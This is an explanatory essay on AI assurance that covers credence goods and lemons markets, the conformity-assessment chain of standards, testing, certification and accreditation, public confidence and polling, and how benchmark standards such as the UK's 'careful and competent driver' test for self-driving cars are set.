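# Benchmark standards, assurance and public confidence in AI products and services

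## Why buyers of AI products need someone else to check them

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating how trustworthy an AI system is, and communicating the result to people who must decide whether to rely on it. Most of these systems are ordinary products and services, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides on loans, drives taxis or gives health advice. Few buyers can check these products themselves, and the applicants, borrowers and patients affected by them can usually check even less. With assurance, someone else does the checking. The aim is public confidence, meaning a widely shared expectation that a kind of product will perform acceptably. This confidence should be warranted, meaning that it is based on evidence about the product and would disappear given contrary evidence.

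### Quality that stays hidden after use

Economists classify goods by how buyers learn their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying for them, but learns about a wine by drinking it (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repair is the standard example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

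In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a customer can lose. Undertreatment is a cheap remedy when the customer needed an expensive one, overtreatment is the reverse, and overcharging is billing for expensive work when the customer needed and got cheap work. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this gap if informed patients are harder to overtreat, though doctors' families may differ from other people in more than medical knowledge.

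AI advice fits the pattern. Suppose a company sells clinics a chatbot that takes a patient's symptoms and recommends emergency care, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. One patient with a headache follows the advice to rest, and the headache is gone two days later. The advice may have been sound, or it may have been careless and the patient lucky, since most headaches pass. Another patient follows the advice to go to the emergency department, where the doctors find nothing. The recommendation could have been overtreatment or reasonable caution, and the patient cannot tell which.

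The clinic sees more cases than any patient does, but still too few to judge the chatbot quickly. Suppose one patient in 200 has a real emergency and the chatbot misses 5% of emergencies. That makes one missed emergency in every 4,000 conversations, or about one every 40 weeks for a clinic with 100 conversations a week. The clinic might not hear about it, because a patient who gets worse at home may well go to a hospital instead. A better chatbot that missed only 2% would produce one miss about every 100 weeks. Using only its own experience, the clinic would need years to tell the two products apart, and the company would probably have replaced both versions by then.

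*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AI generally. It classes fairness, privacy and safety against rare threats as credence attributes, which outsiders can detect only as trends across many observations. An organised third party can collect those observations, but a single user cannot. The paper adds a second category, "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. One example is whether the company tested its chatbot rigorously before selling it.

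Economists disagree about when competition can keep sellers honest without an outside checker. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition removes fraud at no cost if customers are alike, if diagnosis and repair are so much cheaper together that customers stay with one expert, and if customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for an insufficient remedy. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model suppliers with queues and customers who differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. The chatbot's market looks closer to Chiu and Karni's model, because patients differ a great deal and liability does little for someone who never learns that the advice was bad.

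It may also matter whether the expert is a person or a language model. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that human experts in laboratory versions of these markets cooperate moderately because they care about other people, and it treats how well language models do in the same position as an open question.

### When good and bad products look alike

The company that sells the chatbot has a different temptation from the mechanic's. If clinics pay a flat subscription, the company can save money by building a worse product, but it earns nothing extra by sending patients to hospital needlessly. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses this problem in the used-car market, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

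Suppose ten companies sell symptom chatbots to clinics. Five of the chatbots are good, and each costs £80,000 a year to supply and is worth £100,000 to a clinic. The other five are bad, and each costs £20,000 and is worth £30,000. Clinics know that half are bad but can't tell which, so a clinic that is neutral about risk will pay at most the average value, £65,000. The makers of good chatbots would lose £15,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Clinics realise that only bad chatbots remain and will pay at most £30,000. The good chatbots are no longer sold, even though each sale would have left the clinic and the company £20,000 better off in total. At least eight of the ten chatbots would have to be good to prevent this, because with seven the average value would be £79,000, still less than a good one costs to supply.

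If an independent body certifies good chatbots at a cost of £10,000 for each clinic supplied, a good product costs £90,000 and is worth £100,000. Its maker can stay in business, provided that the bad products fail certification. If all ten companies apply and the certifier wrongly passes just one bad chatbot, the six certified products are worth about £88,300 on average, and the good companies lose money again. The margins in this example are deliberately thin. Wider margins would allow for more mistakes, though never an unlimited number.

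In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p*, only owners of cars worth *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, and that is always less than the price. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it prevents as well as the money buyers lose to cheats. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes something similar among corporate customers, many of whom don't adopt AI because they are uncertain about its risks.

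*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made 30 yes-or-no judgements about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, either alone or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

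With no information about the systems, people learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. An accuracy label helped, even though a third of the lemons also had a good label. People who saw the label delegated about as often as before but chose fewer lemons, and they earned significantly more except in the market where 90% of the systems were lemons. People with full information could identify a good system every time, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, on tasks where earlier studies put unaided human accuracy at 50 to 60%.

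The set-up made judging products harder than it is in practice in one way and easier in another. A fresh pool of systems appeared after every decision, so nobody could get to know a product as a clinic might over several years. But a system that does worse than a coin toss is much easier to catch than a real chatbot that misses slightly too many emergencies.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licensing as institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees and brands depend on customers noticing a failure and then claiming on the guarantee or shopping elsewhere. Customers often can't notice failures in credence qualities, which leaves the options where an expert examines the product or its maker for them. Akerlof also warns that such institutions concentrate power, which has harmful consequences of its own.

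### Four steps between a value and a buyer

Other industries faced this problem long before AI. Paid assurance began in accounting, where an independent firm examines a company's accounts so that investors don't have to. Product safety, quality management and cyber security have comparable arrangements. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, proposed applying this model to AI. It borrows five elements from accounting: three parties (the one responsible, the one examining and the one relying on the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a successor, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which includes plans for a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession.

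The full arrangement has four steps. The definitions below mostly follow *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC.

First, somebody writes a standard. The chatbot's standard has to define patient safety in terms a tester can measure, which "the chatbot should be safe" does not do. The tester needs what ISO/IEC call a specified requirement, a "need or expectation that is stated". A committee of doctors, patients and engineers might state three. The chatbot must recommend emergency care to at least 98% of patients who need it. It may recommend emergency care to no more than 10% of patients with minor complaints. Any patient must be able to reach a nurse at any point in the conversation.

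Then a laboratory tests the product, which means determining one or more of its characteristics according to a set procedure. The laboratory gives the chatbot 2,000 written cases for which a panel of doctors has agreed on the right advice. The chatbot recommends emergency care in 394 of the 400 cases that are emergencies, or 98.5%.

People easily confuse these two steps because they use the word "benchmark" for both. In the CDEI's account of accounting, benchmarks are the criteria an examiner applies. AI engineers usually mean a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark test, in the engineers' sense, produces a score such as 98.5%, while a benchmark standard is the level the product must reach. With that score, the chatbot passes if the standard is 98% and fails if it is 99%, and nobody can work out from the score which standard is right. A high score on one measure also doesn't show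 much by itself. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would catch all 400 emergencies, which is why the committee also set a limit for minor complaints.

The third step is certification, in which an independent body states in writing that the product meets the standard. The body normally carries out an audit first, which is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria fixed in advance. For the chatbot, the auditor might look at the laboratory's results, the company's records of complaints and its procedure for releasing updates. If the company makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration rather than certification, and an examination by a consultant under the company's control still counts as the company's own. A certificate applies to a stated scope, which here might be version 3 of the chatbot, in English, for adults, and it is not in itself a legal guarantee. The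 certifier may repeat its checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product falls below the standard.

Finally, an accreditation body examines the certification firm, because a clinic that cannot judge a chatbot probably cannot judge the firm either. Accreditation is formal recognition that the firm is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, has a programme for firms that certify how organisations manage their AI. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body's own authority may come from government, contracts or acceptance in the market.

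At the end of this process, the clinic's manager sees a mark on a product page. The manager has not read the 2,000 cases and does not need to if the people at each step did their work.

### The argument for assurance

That "if" covers a good deal. Set out in full, the argument that assurance can give the public well-founded confidence in AI products has six premises:

1. The standard is set at the right level. For the chatbot, 98% of emergencies is a defensible figure, and a product that reaches it is good enough to use.
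2. A product can be shown to meet the standard and to go on meeting it. Results on written cases carry over to real patients, and they still hold after the company updates the software.
3. The values that society seeks can be written as requirements. Safety, fairness, privacy and human control survive translation into things an assessor can check.
4. The certificate covers the product and the claim that matter. A clinic that wants to know whether the advice is safe gets a certificate about the advice, and not, say, one about the company's paperwork.
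5. The assessor is competent and independent, and so able to find a fault and willing to report it.
6. The public reads the certificate rightly. Patients and clinics take it to mean what it does mean, and they change their minds if the certifier withdraws it.

If all six hold, the people who rely on a certified product have good reason to do so, and their confidence is warranted.

Cihon and colleagues describe two general ways a certification scheme can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a certified product does not meet the criteria, which happens when premise 2 or premise 5 is false. In "means-ends decoupling", the product meets the criteria but the scheme still misses its purpose, because the criteria were too low, too narrow or aimed at the wrong thing. Premises 1, 3 and 4 rule out this second failure.

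Since the argument needs all six premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, all six would be true only about 53% of the time. The premises are not really independent, since a competent assessor is also more likely to notice a poor test. Most can also be partly true. For example, a standard may be slightly too low, or a certificate may cover most of what a clinic cares about. The sixth premise differs from the others because it concerns the audience. People who read certificates correctly would discount one from an incompetent assessor, so a scheme that failed on premise 5 would win little confidence from them. But those who trust any official-looking mark would remain confident in the chatbot whether or not anyone had tested it.

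## What public confidence is and when it is warranted

The argument for assurance is about confidence, which surveys and laws often do not distinguish from trust, trustworthiness, reliance or the acceptance of a risk.

### Confidence and its neighbours

Many people who are confident in a product have never thought about it. Someone who turns on a kitchen tap expects clean water without having formed any opinion of the water company.

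The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust. In his terms, people have confidence when they don't consider any alternative, as when they leave home in the morning without a weapon. They trust when they see that someone could let them down and choose to go ahead anyway. When things go wrong, people who had confidence blame outside circumstances, while those who trusted may also regret their choice.

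The same product can involve both trust and confidence. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot because that is how the clinic books appointments has confidence at most. The manager who compared two chatbots and signed a contract with one company trusts that company. People often encounter AI as the patient does, without choosing it. Job applicants don't choose the software that ranks them, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) points out that citizens often have no choice about using a public service, whether or not they want AI involved in it.

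Trust usually involves a belief about motives as well. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare facility whose procedures are comprehensive and up to date. A patient could judge the facility reliable and still not trust it, suspecting that the staff don't care about patients or won't follow the procedures. Some philosophers conclude that software can be reliable but cannot be an object of trust, because it has no motives. The argument for assurance doesn't depend on whether they are right, because people can expect a product to perform acceptably either way.

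Trustworthiness is a property of the product or the organisation, and a product can have it even if nobody relies on it. Ho and Caals summarise the philosopher Onora O'Neill's position as being that there is little point in studying trust without also asking what deserves it, so the focus should be on evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

Reliance is behaviour, so it can occur without confidence. An applicant who thinks the ranking software is unfair still submits a CV because there is no other way to apply for the job. Accepting a risk means judging that a danger is worth bearing, which people can do even if they have a low opinion of the product. A patient who expects a chatbot to miss one emergency in ten might still accept those odds at three in the morning when no doctor is available. Research on risk finds a strong correlation between trust in institutions and acceptance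 of risks, but Laux and colleagues note that it is unclear which causes which. People may accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, or they may trust the regulator because they already like the technology.

### Four combinations of confidence and quality

People may or may not be confident in a product, and the product may or may not be trustworthy, which gives four cases.

| | Trustworthy product | Untrustworthy product |
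|---|---|---|
| **People are confident** | Patients follow the advice of a chatbot that catches nearly all emergencies | Borrowers feel safe because a person reviews the software's loan decisions, but the reviewer approves everything |
| **People are not confident** | Passengers refuse self-driving taxis that crash far less often than human drivers | Applicants avoid an employer whose hiring software ranks people on irrelevant details |

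The idle reviewer is a realistic worry. Laux and colleagues found ample evidence that people trust automated decisions more when a human takes part, and they warn that this could be true even if the human has little or no effect on the outcome.

Two patients may both be confident in the good chatbot, one because the clinic checks every month that the chatbot's certificate is still valid, and the other because they like the logo. Both are right today, but if an update made the chatbot worse and it lost its certificate, only the first patient would hear of it and stop using the chatbot. So only the first patient's confidence is warranted. That patient doesn't have to read the evidence personally, as long as somebody does and the patient is told of any problem.

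Passengers who refuse the safe taxis may be mistaken, but low confidence in a trustworthy product can also be reasonable. Laux and colleagues cite the philosopher Naomi Scheman's argument that groups that have historically faced discrimination can rationally distrust credentials that other people accept.

A simple example shows why higher confidence is a poor target. Suppose two chatbots each see 5,000 patients with emergencies. The good one misses 2% of them and the bad one misses 20%. Patients either rely on their chatbot or call a nurse, who misses 5%. If half of the patients rely on each chatbot, 800 emergencies are missed in total. An advertising campaign that raises reliance on both chatbots to 80% increases the total to 980, because the bad chatbot adds more missed emergencies than the good one prevents. If reliance on the good chatbot instead rises to 80% and reliance on the bad one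 falls to 20%, only 530 are missed. Average reliance is still 50% in that case, so a government that measured success by average confidence would prefer the advertising campaign.

Honest information can also lower confidence. Laux and colleagues cite an example from O'Neill in which the public apparently became more mistrustful of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry after the UK required detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. Whether this was a failure depends on how much trust the laboratories deserved.

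### Is an acceptable risk enough?

The European Union's AI Act has prompted a dispute about the difference between a trustworthy product and one whose risks are acceptable. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 to deal with the risks of AI and to get more people to use it, and saw lack of trust as a main obstacle to use. Laux and colleagues argue that the proposal treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. The proposal bans systems with unacceptable risks. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level and complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before the product goes on sale.

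Under the proposal, the developer would mostly decide which risks are acceptable, although it has a financial interest in accepting them. For many high-risk systems, it could also choose to do the conformity assessment itself. The proposal gave citizens little say, though they may see the risks very differently from experts.

Laux and colleagues object to the timing as well. They think trustworthiness has to be established and maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so nobody can determine whether a complex system is trustworthy before it goes on the market. They also doubt that the label would bring people's trust into line with quality. Their review of 71 papers on trust in public-sector AI, 33 of them empirical, found that trust depended heavily on the task. In one experiment, people in Japan trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting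 waste. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, so there was little evidence that the Act would win Europeans' trust.

Ho and Caals give the best reply. Nobody has time to assess everything they rely on, so people need substitutes for their own assessment. They read the Act as a system of such substitutes, or "proxies of trustworthiness". A product's risk class determines which requirements apply to it, and the Act divides the work of judging between developers, the organisations that use their systems, national authorities and EU bodies, so trustworthiness depends on the whole arrangement and not only on one developer's judgement. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and for testing in real-world conditions. Ho and Caals take these provisions as an acknowledgement that the standard proxies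 have limits and that the system may have to adapt.

This answers the complaint about timing fairly well, especially since even the 2021 proposal required developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. It is less convincing about who decides whether the risks are acceptable. A proxy is useful if good products tend to have it and bad ones tend not to. A developer's own finding that its risks are acceptable is a poor proxy by that standard, because nearly every developer that wants to sell will reach it. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept acceptability as the threshold for remaining risks.

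The criticism that the EU was trying to engineer public trust applies more to the proposal than to the final law. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. That is probably for the best, because a law that requires products to deserve confidence still can't require anyone to feel it.

### What people tell pollsters

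Polls show fairly clearly how Americans feel about AI in general, but much less clearly how they feel about particular AI products. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one.

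Wording affects the size of the gap. When Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. That 34% is nearly four times the share who were more excited than concerned in Pew's survey.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that survey, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human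 control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

It is hard to infer people's confidence in a product from these answers. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still expect their bank's fraud detection to work. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." Good test results for a symptom chatbot would be irrelevant to that concern.

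Some survey questions are about AI products or particular uses of AI. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said that AI shouldn't be used at all.

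Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how such AI develops. People's top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Many people clearly want outside control, but they can support a standard without finding it reassuring, and some may support one because they expect companies to behave badly.

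Elsewhere, positive feelings about AI are more common. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that they outweighed negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries in a Gallup poll. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) adds that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. But in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, heavy users were less negative than non-users, so the pattern across countries does not show that using AI makes people afraid of it. Even among the heavy users, 34% had a negative view and only 23% a positive one.

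Academic research has similar limits. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Nearly 60% were surveys, and the largest group (99 studies) concerned AI in general. The review also found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, so two studies of "trust in AI" may have measured different things.

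### Thirty-five people discuss AI assurance

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes a small British study that asked people directly about assurance. It was done for the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Thinks recruited 35 people with varied backgrounds and attitudes to technology. Each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first covered AI, trust in other products and initial reactions to the idea of assurance. The second covered particular checks for four uses of AI: facial recognition for unlocking phones, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and self-driving cars.

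None of the participants had heard the term "AI assurance", but they quickly understood the idea from examples such as car safety tests. They rarely asked whether an ordinary product was safe before using it. They assumed that checks took place and had little interest in the details. Instead, they relied on the brand, what friends and family used, how well made a website looked, whether the company had a strong presence in the UK or EU, and symbols such as the padlock in a web browser. "If a website doesn't have a padlock on it, it's not secure," one woman said. But a padlock only shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too.

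Some of these shortcuts are informative. Phone owners notice when facial recognition keeps failing to recognise them, and a big brand would lose customers over it. Owners are much less likely to find out how often the phone would unlock for a stranger. Familiarity is therefore better evidence that the feature is convenient than that it is secure.

People cared at least as much about who checked a product as about how it was checked. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise to do it, because they expected developers to put profit first when judging their own products. For healthcare, they preferred organisations they knew, such as the NHS. Some saw a clear role for government in certification, while others doubted its competence. Most liked certification as a quick sign that someone had checked a product, and said that knowing it was certified would usually be enough.

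They found "a certified product" clearest. They liked "a certified AI company" least, because they assumed the company would be checking itself. The phrase normally means that an outside body has certified the company, so a real scheme of that kind could lose public confidence because people misunderstand the phrase.

Thinks Insight & Strategy also rated how reassuring people found different terms. "Safety testing", "risk assessment", "validation" and "legally compliant" did well, while "bias audit", "conformity assessment" and "formal verification" did badly. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, which is very strong evidence on that point, but participants thought the term sounded like jargon. They liked "validation" partly because the explanation they saw mentioned an independent check. A company could apparently win confidence just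 by renaming its tests.

Checks for safety reassured people more than checks for fairness. Most participants were unaware that AI could be biased and struggled to see how it could treat job applicants unfairly, although some from ethnic minorities and some who were confident with technology did know. Even those who understood the risk doubted that anyone could test for it, because they thought the testers would be prejudiced too. The study's design may exaggerate the difference between safety and fairness. Participants discussed safety checks for self-driving cars, where the danger is easy to picture, and fairness checks for lesson plans, where many were preoccupied with whether AI belonged in teaching at all. People who had just heard about an unfair loan refusal might have taken a bias audit more seriously.

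Many participants remained wary of self-driving cars, the use that seemed most dangerous, even when told that the cars had been thoroughly tested. Some would consider using one only after the cars were in wide use. This is reasonable if someone collects and publishes the accident figures, because millions of ordinary journeys are good evidence about rare crashes, while one neighbour getting home safely is hardly any. Participants were already comfortable with phone unlocking, which seemed the safest use, and didn't need to hear about assurance.

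Some of their objections had nothing to do with how well a product works. They worried more about job losses than about bias, and disliked the prospect of losing human contact in healthcare and education. Thinks Insight & Strategy classes these concerns as outside the scope of assurance. Someone who prefers a doctor to a well-tested chatbot hasn't misjudged the chatbot, and a certificate gives them no reason to change their mind.

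### What people say and what they do

Thirty-five people are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, and taking part in a focus group may give people opinions they didn't have before. Thinks Insight & Strategy notes that people asked for more detail about the checks only after discussing them at length, and that they already used products such as Alexa and facial recognition without that detail.

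Polls have large enough samples, but they also record what people say. According to Rutgers, 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% use AI every day. Usage rose quickly while a majority of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers research, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". An employee who uses a chatbot because the boss expects it may have no confidence in it, so usage isn't a reliable measure of confidence either.

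Neither method shows whether people have more confidence in better products. If 60% of people say they are confident in health chatbots, they might all be using good ones or be spread evenly between good and bad. To find out, researchers need products of known quality and a record of which ones people choose, as in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues with simulated lemons. Researchers have also run experiments with labels and seals. Outside the laboratory, if a chatbot lost its certificate after a bad update, researchers could learn from how many patients stopped following its advice.

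## How a benchmark standard is set

A clinic that acts on a chatbot's certificate relies on a performance level that someone else chose, such as the 98% of emergencies in the running example. The first premise of the argument for assurance is that this level is right.

### Rules for companies, products and results

Some standards cover how a company organises its work. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and make someone responsible for them, among other things. MLCommons (2026), a consortium of companies and researchers that builds benchmark tests, points out that the standard does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Two companies could both follow the standard even if one sells a chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies and the other sells one that misses 10%.

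Other standards set a level for the product under test, as the 98% figure does. A standard can also apply to what happens to people once the product is in use, for example by limiting how many patients are seriously harmed after the chatbot tells them to rest. These results are what patients care about, but nobody can observe them before the chatbot goes on sale, and they depend partly on things the company doesn't control, such as whether patients follow the advice.

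Rules for self-driving cars combine all three approaches. A UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026)). According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, the regulations require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a structured argument that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles on the road. They also require the driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

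The combination makes sense, because an inspector can examine a management system long before there have been enough journeys to measure a crash rate. Someone still has to decide how safe the car should be, and there are several ways to do that.

### As good as a person

An obvious approach is to compare the product with people who do the same job. Society seems to tolerate their mistakes, since it lets them work. A product that makes fewer mistakes should therefore be an improvement.

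Basing the standard on human performance assumes that somebody knows how often people err, but organisations often measure software more carefully than they ever measured their staff. It also assumes that people and products make similar kinds of mistakes. Human advisers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a product that misreads a tax rule will misread it for every customer the rule affects, on the same day. The product could have the lower error rate and still do more damage if its errors were more serious.

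Even a fair comparison of overall error rates can hide worse results for some users. Suppose human advisers err in 2% of cases and a product errs in 1.5%, but the product's error rate is 4% for a tenth of its users, perhaps people with unusual employment histories, and about 1.2% for everyone else. The table applies these rates to 100,000 customers, assuming that human advisers err equally often in both groups.

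| | Errors by human advisers | Errors by the product |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth with worse results (10,000 people) | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else (90,000 people) | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| All customers | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The product passes a standard that requires it to do better than human advisers on average, but fails one that requires no group to be worse off, because it doubles the number of errors in the smaller group. The average standard lets 700 fewer errors in the larger group offset 200 more in the smaller one, and the people who suffer the extra errors may not accept that trade-off.

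A rule that no group may be worse off requires someone to decide which groups count, since almost any product will do worse than a person for some sufficiently small set of customers. It also requires figures for how well people served each group before the product was introduced. If human advisers had erred in 5% of cases in the smaller group, the product would have been an improvement for everyone.

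If the company in this example can recognise the smaller group in advance, it can send those customers to human advisers, which is better than approving or rejecting the product for everyone. The total falls to 1,300 errors, and nobody is worse off than before. A standard could require this by limiting the product to the customers it serves well.

### Careful and competent drivers

British law uses human drivers as a benchmark for the safety of self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

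The choice of comparator followed years of argument. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three comparators: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, with the vehicle required to be safer overall. Everyone who responded to their consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The Commissions recommended that the minister set the standard.

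An average driver can crash much more often than a careful one. Suppose that 90% of driving is careful and leads to one crash per million miles, while the other 10%, by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, leads to 11. The average is then two crashes per million miles, so a car that matched the average driver would crash twice as often as a careful driver. The Act's second aim would also be in doubt, since replacing average drivers with cars that crash just as often would leave the roads no safer.

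The Department for Transport published a draft statement on 17 June 2026. The Act allows for a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, or higher, and the department proposes the equivalent standard. Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, staying in control, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and behaving predictably. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027 (CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026)), so the standard could still change. The transport technology association ITS UK called the draft a "strong and sensible foundation" (ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026)).

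Others think the level is too low. The Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025 and published its *Automated vehicles* summary of responses in 2026. Some respondents thought that any comparison with human drivers risks entrenching an unambitious standard, because the public expects far more of a machine, as it does of railways and airlines. The department also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that setting the level above that of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

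American evidence suggests that a higher level is attainable. Research by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. These figures come from one company on American roads and don't directly compare Waymo with careful drivers, but both reductions are larger than the 50% reduction from the average that careful driving would achieve in the invented example above.

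The Department for Transport gives three main reasons for not setting a standard above "careful and competent". Nobody has defined one. A higher standard would go beyond the UN regulation, so manufacturers would face extra requirements in Britain. It would also probably delay the cars and their safety benefits.

Delay can indeed cause more harm than a lenient standard. Suppose that human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, that self-driving cars at the proposed standard would injure 50, and that cars at a stricter standard would injure 40 but arrive two years later. For simplicity, assume that the cars replace all human drivers at once. Over ten years, the proposed standard leads to 500 serious injuries and the stricter one to 520. Over 15 years, the stricter standard is better, with 720 against 750. But the best policy over either period is to start with the proposed standard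 and tighten it after two years, which leads to 420 injuries over ten years and 620 over 15. The department's argument therefore supports starting with the proposed standard but gives little reason to keep it.

### Describing good driving without a number

A government can choose a comparator and still leave the required level of performance vague. In six public workshops that the department commissioned, participants gave moderate support to "careful and competent" but often found it ambiguous. They supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. They also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviours rather than statistics. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test, and others liked the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one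 good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department decided against the numerical target that some people wanted, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large fleets of self-driving cars, so it would take a long time to collect enough data for a statistically sound conclusion. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. A collision target could not be used for the first authorisations, because those cars would not yet have a record on British roads.

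The draft instead relies on the assumption that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible for people, because someone who handles a roundabout well in a driving test can usually also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. Software may have the first ability without the second, so good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence about a car than about a person. As a partial safeguard, the Act requires the minister to publish an annual report on how the vehicles perform, including whether they meet the two aims.

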